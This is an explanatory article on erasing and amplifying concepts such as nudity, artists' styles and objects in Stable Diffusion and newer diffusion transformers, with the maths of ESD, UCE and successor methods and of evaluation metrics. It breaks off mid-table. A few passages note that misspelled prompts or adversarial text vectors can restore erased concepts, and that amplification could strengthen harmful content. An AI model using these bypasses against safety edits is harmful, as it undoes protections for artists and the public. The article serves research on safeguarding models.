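# Erasing and amplifying concepts in text-to-image diffusion models, and what this shows about where concepts are stored

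## Diffusion models, concepts and what "stored" can mean

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most such models use diffusion, which means they start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until an image remains. Stable Diffusion is the best-studied diffusion model of this kind, largely because its developers published the code and the weights (the learned numbers that make up the network) in 2022, so anyone can inspect and change it.

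Researchers have since found ways to edit these models so that they stop drawing a chosen thing, and some ways to make them draw a thing more reliably. These edits have practical uses and also serve as experiments. For example, a change to one small part of the network might remove churches from its pictures and affect nothing else. Whether this shows that churches were stored in that part depends on how the model makes a picture and on what "stored" means.

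### From prompt to picture

When Stable Diffusion 1.4 receives the prompt "a photo of a church", the words first go to the text encoder, a network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI built to match pictures with captions. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, the developers used the pretrained encoder and did not train it further. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one vector for each position. *Testing chatbots on the creation of encoders for audio conditioned image generation* (2025) reports that the output in the closely related version 1.5 has 77 positions of 768 numbers each, with room for 75 tokens of text.

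Information inside the encoder flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the vector for "photo" contains nothing about the church, while the vectors for "church" and every later position can. Information about a single word can therefore be spread across many vectors before the model starts generating the image.

In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) save computation by working on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. One network compresses images into latents, and another, the decoder, turns them back into images. In Stable Diffusion, the latent is a grid eight times smaller than the image in each direction, with four numbers per cell. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with 786,432 colour values, becomes a 64 by 64 grid holding 16,384 numbers. To make a new picture,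 the program starts with a grid of random noise.

The UNet, the denoising network, then takes the noisy latent, the number of the current step and the prompt's vectors, and returns a noise prediction, an estimate of the noise in the latent. A short routine called the scheduler removes some of that estimated noise, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the UNet. This loop commonly runs fifty times, using the same UNet weights each time. The decoder then converts the final latent into pixels in a single pass, and the result should be a photo of a church.

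Rombach and colleagues designed the model so that the compression stage handles fine visual detail and the diffusion stage handles what the picture contains. Research on where concepts are stored therefore concentrates on the text encoder and the UNet.

### How the UNet learns

Training runs the process in reverse. The developers take a captioned image, compress it to a latent z₀, pick a random step t and mix in random noise ε:

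zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The number αₜ shrinks as t grows, so a high t means a latent that is nearly all noise. The UNet receives zₜ, t and the caption's vectors c, and produces its prediction ε̂(zₜ, c, t). The training loss is the squared distance between the true noise and the predicted noise, averaged (E) over images, steps and draws of noise:

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, c, t)‖²

If the true noise in two cells is 0.5 and −1.0, and the UNet predicts 0.3 and −0.6, the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. Training adjusts the weights slightly over hundreds of thousands of steps to reduce this number.

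The word "church" in a caption affects the loss only insofar as it helps the network predict the noise. No term in the loss favors storing what the network learns about churches in one place, so that knowledge could end up in a handful of weights or spread across millions. Researchers have to examine the trained network to find out which.

### How the words reach the image

A UNet is named for its U shape, in which blocks first shrink the grid and then enlarge it. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) counts 70 layers in Stable Diffusion's UNet. Convolution layers combine each cell with its neighbours. Self-attention layers pass information between distant parts of the picture. The prompt's vectors enter through cross-attention layers, which many of the editing methods target.

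In a cross-attention layer, each region of the image yields a vector called a query. Each token of the prompt yields two vectors, a key and a value. The layer compares every query with every key, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and gives each region a mixture of the values in those proportions:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query or key, and softmax turns scores into proportions. Suppose there are only two tokens, and a region near the top of the picture has a scaled score of 0 for "photo" and 2 for "church". Softmax gives 0.12 and 0.88, so the region receives mostly the value of "church". A word's key determines where in the picture it has influence, and its value determines what it contributes there.

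The learned key and value matrices produce these vectors from the text encoder's output alone. They are therefore an obvious place to start for changing how "church" affects a picture without altering the rest of the model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) calls the cross-attention weights "a gateway to the prompt". This describes the weights as something the prompt's information passes through, which is different from saying that they store concepts.

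### Classifier-free guidance

A model that simply followed its noise predictions would often follow the prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the developers occasionally replace the caption with an empty one (10 per cent of the time for version 1.4), so that the same UNet also learns to predict noise with no prompt at all. When it generates a picture, the program asks for two predictions at each step, one with the prompt c and one with the empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference between them:

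ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, ∅, t) + s · [ε̂(zₜ, c, t) − ε̂(zₜ, ∅, t)]

The guidance scale s is 7.5 by default in Stable Diffusion, as *LLM-grounded Diffusion* (2023) notes. Suppose that for one number in the latent the unprompted prediction is 0.20 and the prediction for "a photo of a church" is 0.30. The guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, far beyond either of them. A scale of 1 would give back the plain prompted value, 0.30. Higher scales tie the picture more closely to the prompt and reduce the variety of the results. (Some papers, Ho and Salimans's included, write the same rule with a strength of s − 1, so that 6.5 in their notation is 7.5 here.)

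Guidance also magnifies the effect of edits. If an edit shrinks the gap in the example from 0.10 to 0.05 without changing the unprompted prediction, the guided value falls from 0.95 to 0.575. If the edit closes the gap entirely, the word "church" no longer affects this value, which stays at 0.20 at any guidance scale.

### Concepts, erasure and amplification

A concept here is anything that a prompt can name and a viewer can recognise in the image, such as an object, an artist's style, a person or a kind of content. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023), an interactive guide for lay readers, compares two prompts for a cute bunny, one of which adds the words "pixar character". The added words make the bunny more cartoonish without changing its pose.

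Erasure is an edit that makes the model rarely or never draw a chosen concept, called the target concept, when prompted for it. Amplification is an edit that makes the model draw an existing concept more often or more recognisably. Both definitions concern only the pictures the model produces, so an erased model can still contain much of what it once used to draw the target.

*VisualErase* (2026) lists the usual concerns behind erasure: copyrighted artistic styles, recognisable people and explicit content. All three come from training data too large to filter thoroughly. CompVis warns in its model card that the training set contains adult material and that the model has partly memorised images that appear in it more than once. Users soon found that prompting for "art in the style of" a living artist could produce passable imitations, and by 2023 several artists had sued the makers of Stable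 Diffusion.

Gandikota and colleagues explain why they sought an alternative to filtering and retraining. Users with access to the code can switch off a filter that blocks unsafe images after generation. Retraining on cleaner data takes a great deal of computing. CompVis put the training of the first version at 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. Editing the weights takes far less computing, and the developer can release the edited model without a filter.

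Researchers usually test erasure on nudity, artists' styles and ordinary objects, the three tasks in *AEGIS* (2026). Few people need to erase an ordinary object such as a church, but objects make good test cases because an image classifier can count the images that contain them.

Amplification has been studied less than erasure, but the need for it is clear. According to its model card, Stable Diffusion cannot write legible text, often gets faces wrong and struggles with prompts such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. It also draws some everyday objects badly. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, distinguish amplification, which works with what the model has already learned, from the better-known practice of teaching a model a new object from photographs. They also point out that a malicious user could strengthen a harmful concept in the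 same way.

### Three meanings of "a concept is stored here"

Papers on this subject describe where knowledge "resides" or "is stored", but they do not all use these terms in the same sense. This is partly because a network has both weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, and activations, the numbers that pass through its layers during a run, which differ each time.

In their restoration test, Basu and colleagues run a prompt normally and record every layer's activity. They then run it again with random noise added to the vector of the key word, such as "church", so that the church disappears from the picture. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but copy one layer's recorded activity back in at each step. If the church returns, they count that layer among the places where the knowledge is stored.

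Nguyen and colleagues apply a deletion test to a model's weights. They set selected weights to zero, and if the model then stops generating churches but still generates other images properly, they regard those weights as where the church concept is stored.

The editing test shows only whether a change at a given place has the desired effect. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe how researchers use it on language models. The researchers edit a likely location and, if the behaviour changes as expected, take this as evidence that the behaviour is localized there. It is easy to draw the same inference from erasure methods that retrain or recalculate part of an image model.

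Each of these tests may reveal little about storage, as a stereo system shows. Suppose a recording of a church bell is stored on a disc, and a cable only carries the signal from the player to the loudspeaker. If someone swaps in a blank disc, the sound stops, but feeding a previously recorded signal of the bell into the cable brings it back, so the cable passes the restoration test. Cutting the cable stops the sound, so it passes the deletion test. It also passes the editing test, because a filter fitted to it can block the bell's pitch.

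With small changes to the system, the tests start to disagree:

- Run two cables side by side, either of which is enough. Restoring the signal in one brings the bell back, but cutting one changes nothing.
- Consider the power cord. Pull it out and the bell stops. During the run with the blank disc, however, the power was on already, so "restoring" it does nothing.
- Take a spare input on the amplifier with nothing plugged into it. Restoring its silence has no effect, and neither does removing it. But feed in a mirror image of the bell's sound wave and the two cancel out. The edit works at a place that had no part in the sound.

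*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to experiments of this kind, explains that restoring activity tests whether a part is sufficient to bring a behaviour back, while breaking a part tests whether it is necessary, and that neither result implies the other. When two parts back each other up, like the parallel cables, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but deleting only one doesn't remove it. If the two parts must work together, deleting either one is enough to remove the behaviour, and both must be restored to bring it back. The guide also explains why restoring a cable works so well. A late part of a network has already received everything that earlier parts computed, so restoring it restores the results of their computation too.

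The editing test can disagree with the other tests in real networks, as it does in the stereo example. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that they could change a language model's facts by editing layers where the restoration test had located little of the information. Wang and Veitch got equally good results from edits at randomly chosen places. Neither paper concerns images, so for diffusion models their findings are only a reason for caution.

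Cutting the cable silences every recording, whereas removing the disc silences only the bell, so checking what else an intervention destroys rules out the crudest mistakes. But the filter in the cable can also silence only the bell, so this check can't always tell the disc from the cable. A claim of localization, meaning that a concept depends on a small identifiable part of the network, therefore needs a comparison with the same intervention somewhere else. If the intervention works equally well in many places, success at one of them is weak evidence of where the concept is.

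### Which models the evidence comes from

Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4. Gandikota and colleagues used it in 2023, and it was still the default in *AEGIS* in 2026. Using the same model makes results easier to compare, but its UNet design is no longer typical. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the UNet with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into small patches and passes them through a stack of transformer blocks like those in language models. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes this as the dominant design in advanced diffusion models, and *Generative Models* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3 among the models that use it.

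Some newer models also differ from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in how they process the prompt. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes several of them. PixArt-α still uses cross-attention. FLUX has separate branches for the prompt and the image, updates both from block to block, and joins them in shared attention layers. The prompt's vectors have therefore already mixed with the image by the time they reach a later block, whereas in Stable Diffusion 1.4 every cross-attention key and value matrix receives the same vectors from the text encoder. As a result, an edit to a UNet's key and value matrices has no exact counterpart in FLUX, and a map of where Stable Diffusion 1.4 stores a concept such as churches may not apply to it.

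## Erasing a concept by retraining or recalculating weights

Most methods for erasing a concept from Stable Diffusion's weights take one of two approaches. The first is to retrain part of the network briefly, until its noise predictions for the target concept have changed. The second is to write the desired change as an equation and solve it for the new weights, without training. The best-known examples, both from 2023, are Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) for the first approach and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) for the second. Their designers chose which layers to change mainly by reasoning about what each kind of layer does, and neither method includes a search for where the model stores the concept.

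### ESD: training the model away from a concept

ESD needs the name of the concept and no pictures. It starts with two copies of the UNet, one that stays frozen and one that the program trains. For the target concept "church", a training step goes like this:

1. The copy in training begins to draw a church and stops partway, which leaves a partly formed latent zₜ.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the prompt "church" and once with the empty prompt.
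3. The program combines the two predictions into a goal that points away from "church".
4. The program adjusts the trained copy so that its own prediction for "church" moves closer to the goal.

Gandikota and colleagues run 1,000 of these steps, with one latent in each. The goal is

g = ε̂_old(zₜ, ∅, t) − η · [ε̂_old(zₜ, c, t) − ε̂_old(zₜ, ∅, t)]

and the loss, as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes it out, is the average squared distance between that goal and the new prediction:

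L = E ‖ε̂_new(zₜ, c, t) − g‖²

The formula for g is the one for classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed, and η sets how far past the unprompted prediction the goal lies. In the earlier guidance example, the unprompted prediction was 0.20 and the prediction for a church was 0.30, so with η = 1 the goal is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. If training reaches this goal without changing the unprompted prediction, guidance at a scale of 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, where the original model gave 0.95. The word "church" still strongly affects the picture, but now it steers it away from churches.

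The formula comes from a statement about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues want each image x to become less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Setting η = 1 reduces the likelihood of an image that the model considers 90% likely to show a church by a factor of nine, relative to an image it considers 10% likely to show one. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) is proportional to P(x | c) / P(x). A diffusion model's noise predictions correspond to the slopes of the logarithms of these probabilities, so dividing the probabilities becomes subtracting one noise prediction from another.

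A larger η erases more. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity, raising η from 1 to 3 and then to 10 increased the share of nude images removed from 83 to 88 and then 92 per cent, but it also made pictures of ordinary objects progressively worse.

### Which layers ESD retrains

The same loss can be used to retrain different weights, and Gandikota and colleagues offer two versions. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. ESD-u instead retrains the rest of the UNet, including the convolution and self-attention layers.

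The distinction is based on a comparison of two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Of the two layers examined, the cross-attention layer contributed to the car when the word was in the prompt, while the self-attention layer contributed features of the car in both pictures.

After ESD-x erased Van Gogh's style, the model no longer imitated it when a prompt named him, and its imitations of other painters changed little. ESD-u also removed traces of Van Gogh from the imitations of other painters. This wider effect helps when erasing nudity, because many of the prompts that produce nude images never mention it. On a set of test prompts for sexual content, two automatic classifiers together flagged 35 per cent of the original model's images. With η = 3, ESD-x reduced this to 23 per cent and ESD-u to 12 per cent.

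ESD-x can also affect phrases that were not used in training, however. Gandikota and colleagues erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, among them "Parisian Iron Lady" and "Famous Tower in Paris", and then prompted the edited models for the Eiffel Tower by name. The original model had drawn it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. Cross-attention layers receive vectors rather than words, so an edit for one phrase also affects phrases with similar vectors.

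ESD-u does not fully erase some objects. After an edit to erase "church", the model often left out the crosses but kept the building. An image classifier still recognised a church in 54 per cent of the pictures, compared with 74 per cent before the edit.

### UCE: solving for the new matrices

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaced the thousand training steps with a calculation that takes less than a minute. The calculation changes only the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers.

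Each of these matrices, W, turns a text vector c into an output Wc. UCE takes a list E of concepts to erase, an anchor concept for each of them, and a list P of concepts to preserve. For an erased concept, the new matrix should give the output that the old matrix gave for the anchor. For a preserved concept, it should give the same output as before. Usually no matrix can satisfy every demand exactly, so UCE looks for the one with the smallest total squared error:

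minimise over W: Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − W_old aᵢ‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

Here aᵢ is the text vector of the anchor for concept cᵢ. To erase an artist, for example, the anchor can be "art". This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points, and it has an exact solution. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero and collecting the terms that contain W gives

W · (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ) = Σ_E W_old aᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ

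and multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket on the left gives the new matrix:

W = (Σ_E W_old aᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ) · (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

Here ccᵀ is a square table of every product of two numbers from c. The inverse exists only if the listed vectors together cover every direction of the text space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE guarantees this by adding one preserved vector along each axis. An older method, TIME, which could make the roses in "a pack of roses" blue by default, preserved only these axis vectors. UCE's main addition is the list of concepts to preserve.

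The program never generates a picture during this calculation. The formula contains text vectors and the old matrix, but nothing from the convolution or self-attention layers, so the result doesn't depend on what those layers have learned about churches.

### A worked example in two dimensions

A case with two dimensions instead of 768 shows how the edit can damage concepts that are on neither list. The old matrix is the identity, so it leaves every vector unchanged. The target concept is (1, 0), and the edit should send it to (0, 0). The list to preserve contains one concept, (0.6, 0.8). The example omits the axis terms for now.

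The target contributes nothing to the first bracket of the solution, because its goal is zero. The preserved concept contributes its table of products:

[0.36  0.48]
[0.48  0.64]

The second bracket is this table plus the target's own, which has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere:

[1.36  0.48]
[0.48  0.64]

Multiplying the first table by the inverse of the second gives the new matrix:

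[0  0.75]
[0  1      ]

The edited matrix has columns (0, 0) and (0.75, 1). The target (1, 0) now goes to (0, 0), as intended. The preserved concept goes to 0.8 × (0.75, 1) = (0.6, 0.8), where it was before. The edit therefore meets both criteria in the objective exactly.

The edit also changes a third concept, at (0, 1), which nobody listed. Its output moves from (0, 1) to (0.75, 1), which gives it a large component in the direction that used to belong to the target, even though the two concepts' vectors are at right angles and have nothing in common. This happens because the preserved concept consists of 0.6 of the target's direction and 0.8 of the other one. After the edit, the target's direction contributes nothing, so the other direction has to supply the missing 0.6, and every concept that uses this other direction changes too.

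The axis terms reduce this effect but have a different drawback. The table shows the outputs when each axis term has a weight of 0, 0.1 or 1 relative to the listed concepts.

| Weight of the axis terms | Target (1, 0) | Preserved (0.6, 0.8) | Unlisted (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.75, 1) |
| 0.1 | (0.13, 0) | (0.53, 0.80) | (0.56, 1) |
| 1 | (0.55, 0) | (0.44, 0.80) | (0.13, 1) |

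As the weight rises, the unlisted concept is damaged less, but more than half of the target remains in the last row, and the preserved concept also starts to shift. A real text space has far more room, so the conflict is less severe for a single concept, but it grows with the number of concepts to erase.

### Later versions of the calculation

RECE (2024) is one of several methods that address weaknesses of UCE, in this case incomplete erasure. According to *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), RECE alternates between making a closed-form edit and deriving an adversarial text vector that still causes the edited model to generate the target concept. It includes each such vector in the next edit. The existence of these vectors is an early sign that the rest of the network can still generate the concept.

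MACE, also from 2024, combines training with calculation to erase many concepts at once. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), it trains a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for each of up to 100 concepts, then merges the adapters in closed form.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, argue that UCE with axis terms can never reduce the drift of preserved concepts to zero. Strictly, there is an exception when the preserved vectors are all at right angles to the target's, but that is unlikely with real text vectors. SPEED therefore allows only changes to the matrix that have no effect on the preserved vectors. It first finds the directions available for such changes, called the null space of the preserved vectors, and then looks for the best erasure among them.

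The null space shrinks as the list of preserved concepts grows. In 768 dimensions, 768 independent vectors would leave no room for an edit. Li and colleagues start with 1,734 artists' names when they erase a style, so they keep only the concepts that a plain erasure would disturb more than average, and add slightly altered copies of these. They also treat directions that the preserved concepts barely use as part of the null space, so the protection is approximate.

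SPEED erased 100 celebrities in 5 seconds, compared with about half an hour for MACE. But SPEED can protect only the concepts its list covers. In the two-dimensional example, the matrix already found is the only one that sends the target to zero and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, so the unlisted concept would still move.

### Keys or values

SPEED edits only the value matrices. To test this choice, Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style in three ways and measured the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt. A lower score here means less of his style remains.

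| Matrices edited | CLIP score for Van Gogh |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.75 |
| Keys only | 27.67 |
| Values only | 26.29 |
| Keys and values | 26.24 |

Editing the values alone achieved nearly as much reduction as editing both the values and the keys. Li and colleagues explain that keys mainly control a picture's layout while values mainly control its content, which fits their roles in cross-attention.

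The comparison is more informative than one successful edit because it applies the same method to two sets of weights. However, it covers only one painter, and editing the keys alone still achieved over 40 per cent of the reduction achieved by editing the keys and values together. The way the edit is calculated matters at least as much as the choice of matrix. In the same experiments, UCE, which edits both keys and values, reduced the score only to 28.10, a smaller reduction than SPEED achieved with the keys alone. Someone who had tried only UCE might have concluded that Van Gogh's style hardly depends on these matrices.

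### What the model draws instead

A model with a concept erased still produces an image when a prompt names that concept, and the methods differ in what they train it to produce instead. ESD specifies only a direction to avoid, without a replacement. *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for tending to turn the target into something completely unrelated.

One alternative is to replace the concept with the empty prompt. ESD's formula would do this if η were 0, because its target would then be the model's prediction without a prompt. UCE uses the empty prompt for nudity, for which a natural substitute is hard to name.

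The usual anchor for a style or a person is a broader category. Li and colleagues, for example, replace painters with "art" and celebrities with "person". Such anchors keep the picture sensible, but *All but One* reports that an earlier method using them also affected nearby concepts. The anchor can also be a specific alternative. Li and colleagues made a newer version of Stable Diffusion draw Batman when the prompt asked for Superman. This edit redirected one name to the output of another and did not locate an absence of Superman in the value matrices. Erasure with the anchor "art" is also a redirection, but to a less specific output.

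### Editing the text encoder

Concepts can also be erased in the text encoder, before the prompt reaches the UNet. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, present HiRM, which changes only the encoder's first transformer block. They chose this block because Basu and colleagues' restoration tests had pointed to it.

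In their first attempt, they also set the training goal at that block, training it to output random vectors for prompts about nudity. On a set of prompts likely to produce nude images, the share that did fell from 24.8 to 0.75 per cent, but images for ordinary captions became much worse. Lee, Kim and Hwang attribute this decline in quality to the early blocks holding partial features that many concepts share. The full meaning of a phrase forms only in later blocks.

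HiRM therefore separates the place of the change from the place of the goal. The program adjusts the weights of the first block, but it measures success at the output of the last one:

L = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖hₜ − k · rₜ‖²

T is the number of token positions, hₜ is the last block's output at position t, rₜ is the vector that should replace it, and k sets the strength. rₜ can be a random direction or the encoding of a broader term, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. Training therefore changes the first block so that the unchanged later blocks turn its output into the desired result.

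Other methods edit different parts of the text encoder. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) updates attention weights in the last of the encoder's twelve layers (layer 11, counting from zero). *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes ReFACT, which applies the closed-form approach to the encoder. None of these edits changes the UNet. Lee, Kim and Hwang could move their edited encoder to FLUX, a diffusion transformer, without retraining it.

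### When text and image share the same weights

Some recent image models have no cross-attention layers, so ESD-x and UCE can't be applied to them in their original form. These models are single-stream diffusion transformers, which combine text and image tokens into one sequence and process both with the same query, key and value matrices. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, Z-Image Turbo, in *Z-Erase*.

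Jiang and colleagues first tried a simple intervention on the activations. They located the target's token in the prompt and zeroed other tokens' attention to it. The concept disappeared, but it came back when the prompt contained a misspelling such as "Eiffle" for "Eiffel".

They then retrained the shared matrices as ESD does, but the model produced only noise, whichever layers they chose. The same matrices process both the word "church" and every patch of the image, so training them to suppress the word also damages the model's ability to draw everything else.

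Their solution applies the change to the text tokens alone. If W is a shared matrix and ΔW the correction that training finds, text tokens pass through W + ΔW and image tokens through the old W. With this separation, the older methods work again. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector found 649 instances of nudity in the original model's pictures, 381 after ESD-x and 161 after Z-Erase, which adds a procedure for balancing erasure against damage. The edited model needs a rule for which matrix to apply to each token, as well as the changed weights, because no single matrix can treat the two kinds of token differently.

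The collapse shows only that a plain change to the shared matrices could not affect the target without ruining the rest. The matrices may still play a role in drawing the target, since corrections to them did erase concepts when the change applied only to text tokens.

### What a successful edit shows

Comparing ESD-u with UCE directly tests the idea that a successful edit reveals where a concept is stored, because the two methods edit none of the same weights. ESD-u changes everything in the UNet except cross-attention, and UCE changes only matrices inside cross-attention. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues compared them on the same ten objects. The original model drew a recognisable French horn in 99.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.4 per cent after ESD-u and zero after UCE.

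Editing only the cross-attention weights can erase French horns, and so can editing only weights outside cross-attention, so a successful edit doesn't show that the edited weights held the whole concept. More plausibly, drawing a French horn on request takes several steps, and an edit at any of them can stop it. The text encoder has to represent the phrase, cross-attention has to pass it on, and the other layers have to form the shape. The edits to the first and last layers of the text encoder are consistent with this explanation.

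A weak result from retraining one set of layers also doesn't show that the concept is stored elsewhere. ESD-x retrained only the cross-attention layers and removed too little nudity, which was the reason for retraining the other layers. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) describes a method that also retrains only cross-attention, but without ESD's negative goal, and it reduced nudity significantly more than ESD-x did. The paper's tentative explanation is that the negative goal was the obstacle, so the limited success of ESD-x may be due more to what it trained the layers to do than to which layers it trained.

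A successful edit shows that the concept can be blocked at the edited location, which may be enough for a developer who wants to release a safer model. But it is weak evidence about where the concept is stored. UCE, for example, leaves the weights of every convolution and self-attention layer unchanged, so whatever those layers had learned about the shape of a French horn is still in the model.

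## Measuring erasure and amplification in generated images

Researchers measure an edit's effects by generating thousands of images before and after it and evaluating them mostly with other neural networks. The metrics capture different things, and a bad edit can score well on any one of them.

### Counting recognisable objects

The usual test for objects uses ImageNette, ten easily recognised classes from the ImageNet photo collection, such as churches, French horns, parachutes and cassette players. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase each class from a separate copy of Stable Diffusion. Each copy then generated 500 images of every class from the prompt "an image of a" plus the class name. ResNet-50, an image classifier, sorted the images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and an image counted as a church only if "church" was the top category.

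An edit should lower accuracy on the target class and leave accuracy on the other nine classes unchanged. Averaged over the ten edits, ESD-u cut accuracy on the target class from 78.2 to 12.6 per cent, but accuracy on the other classes also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent. ESD-u removed the French horn almost perfectly, but that edit lowered accuracy on the other classes the most, from 75.8 to 49.4 per cent.

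A classifier has to pick some category for every picture, and it learned its categories from photographs. It may miss an oddly drawn church that any viewer would recognise, and this is then counted as an erasure that didn't happen. The result also depends on how often the unedited model draws the concept recognisably. Gandikota and colleagues found a recognisable cassette player in 15.6 per cent of the unedited model's attempts (78 images), while Nguyen and colleagues, using the same version of the model, found one in 7.2 per cent (36 images). The gap is too wide to be due to chance, and both rates are so low that there was little to erase.

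Results for the same erasure method can differ even more. Gandikota and colleagues still found a church in 54 per cent of images after ESD, while Nguyen and colleagues found one in only 3.6 per cent. The two groups probably ran ESD with different settings, so comparing results within one paper is much safer than comparing them between papers.

### Text match, realism and change

To rate how well a picture matches a text, CLIP turns the picture into a vector u and the text into a vector v. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them, usually multiplied by 100:

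CLIP score = 100 · (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

After an erasure, the score against the target's name should drop, while the score against ordinary captions should hold steady. The target's score never gets near zero. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) lowered the score for Snoopy from 28.51 to 19.42, the strongest result in their comparison.

A high score doesn't guarantee a good picture either. On captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, Gandikota and colleagues measured 0.1592 for Stable Diffusion's images (without the factor of 100), slightly higher than the 0.1561 for real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues report 31.32 for the same model on COCO captions, or 0.3132 without the factor of 100. This is about twice as high, presumably because they used another version of CLIP.

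FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two whole collections of images. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and the formula compares the features' averages μ and their covariances Σ, which describe how they vary together:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr adds the diagonal entries of a matrix. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If photographs average 5 on that feature with a standard deviation of 2, and generated images average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. A lower FID is better. Researchers usually generate images for 30,000 COCO captions and compare them with COCO's photographs.

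An edit can improve FID by narrowing what a model can generate. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u, FID improved from 14.50 to 13.68, which they suggest may be because COCO contains no nudity. *EMMA*, a benchmark for erasure methods (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), reports a starker case. After ESD erased an art style, FID improved from 111.10 to 86.44 on average, while the share of images showing other requested styles fell from 67.5 to 31.3 per cent. The reference images were again COCO photographs, so a model that has partly lost the ability to produce art styles may well generate images closer to them.

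LPIPS compares two pictures by running both through a network and measuring how much its internal features differ. For style erasure, researchers compare the pictures that the model makes from the same prompt before and after the edit. The distance should be large for the target artist and small for other artists. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Van Gogh, ESD scored 0.412 on the target and 0.303 on other artists, while UCE scored 0.202 and 0.075. ESD therefore changed both the target's and the other artists' pictures more than UCE did. A high LPIPS score also doesn't show that the style has gone, because a new composition in Van Gogh's brushwork would score high as well.

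Human judgement is hard to replace when measuring the erasure of styles. Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 people five real works by an artist plus one more image, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Genuine works averaged 3.85, the unedited model's imitations 3.21, and real works by similar artists 3.16. After erasure with ESD-x, the imitations averaged 1.12. The raters could barely separate the unedited model's imitations from the work of similar artists, which shows that the boundary of a style is blurred before any edit.

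### Counting sexual content

The standard test for nudity uses I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts. Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 134 after ESD-u. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had removed explicit images from the training data, still produced 417. Nguyen and colleagues counted 798 detections for the original model, 229 after UCE and 88 after ESD.

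These totals depend on the detector. Gandikota and colleagues warn that it often gives false alarms in one of its categories, and they checked those images by hand. Nguyen and colleagues add up detections over all categories, so one image can count several times, and some of the categories aren't explicit. The total also falls if the model stops drawing people, and a nudity detector can't distinguish this from drawing them clothed.

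### Why one score is not enough

A model that produced a grey square for every prompt would score very well on every measure that tests only erasure. It would never draw a church, its nudity count would be zero, and its images would have a large LPIPS distance from the original Van Gogh imitations.

The invented figures below show what a second score adds. Suppose the original model always draws churches and 100 other things when prompted, five of which are also buildings.

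| Edited model | Churches removed (%) | Other things kept (%) | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change at all | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
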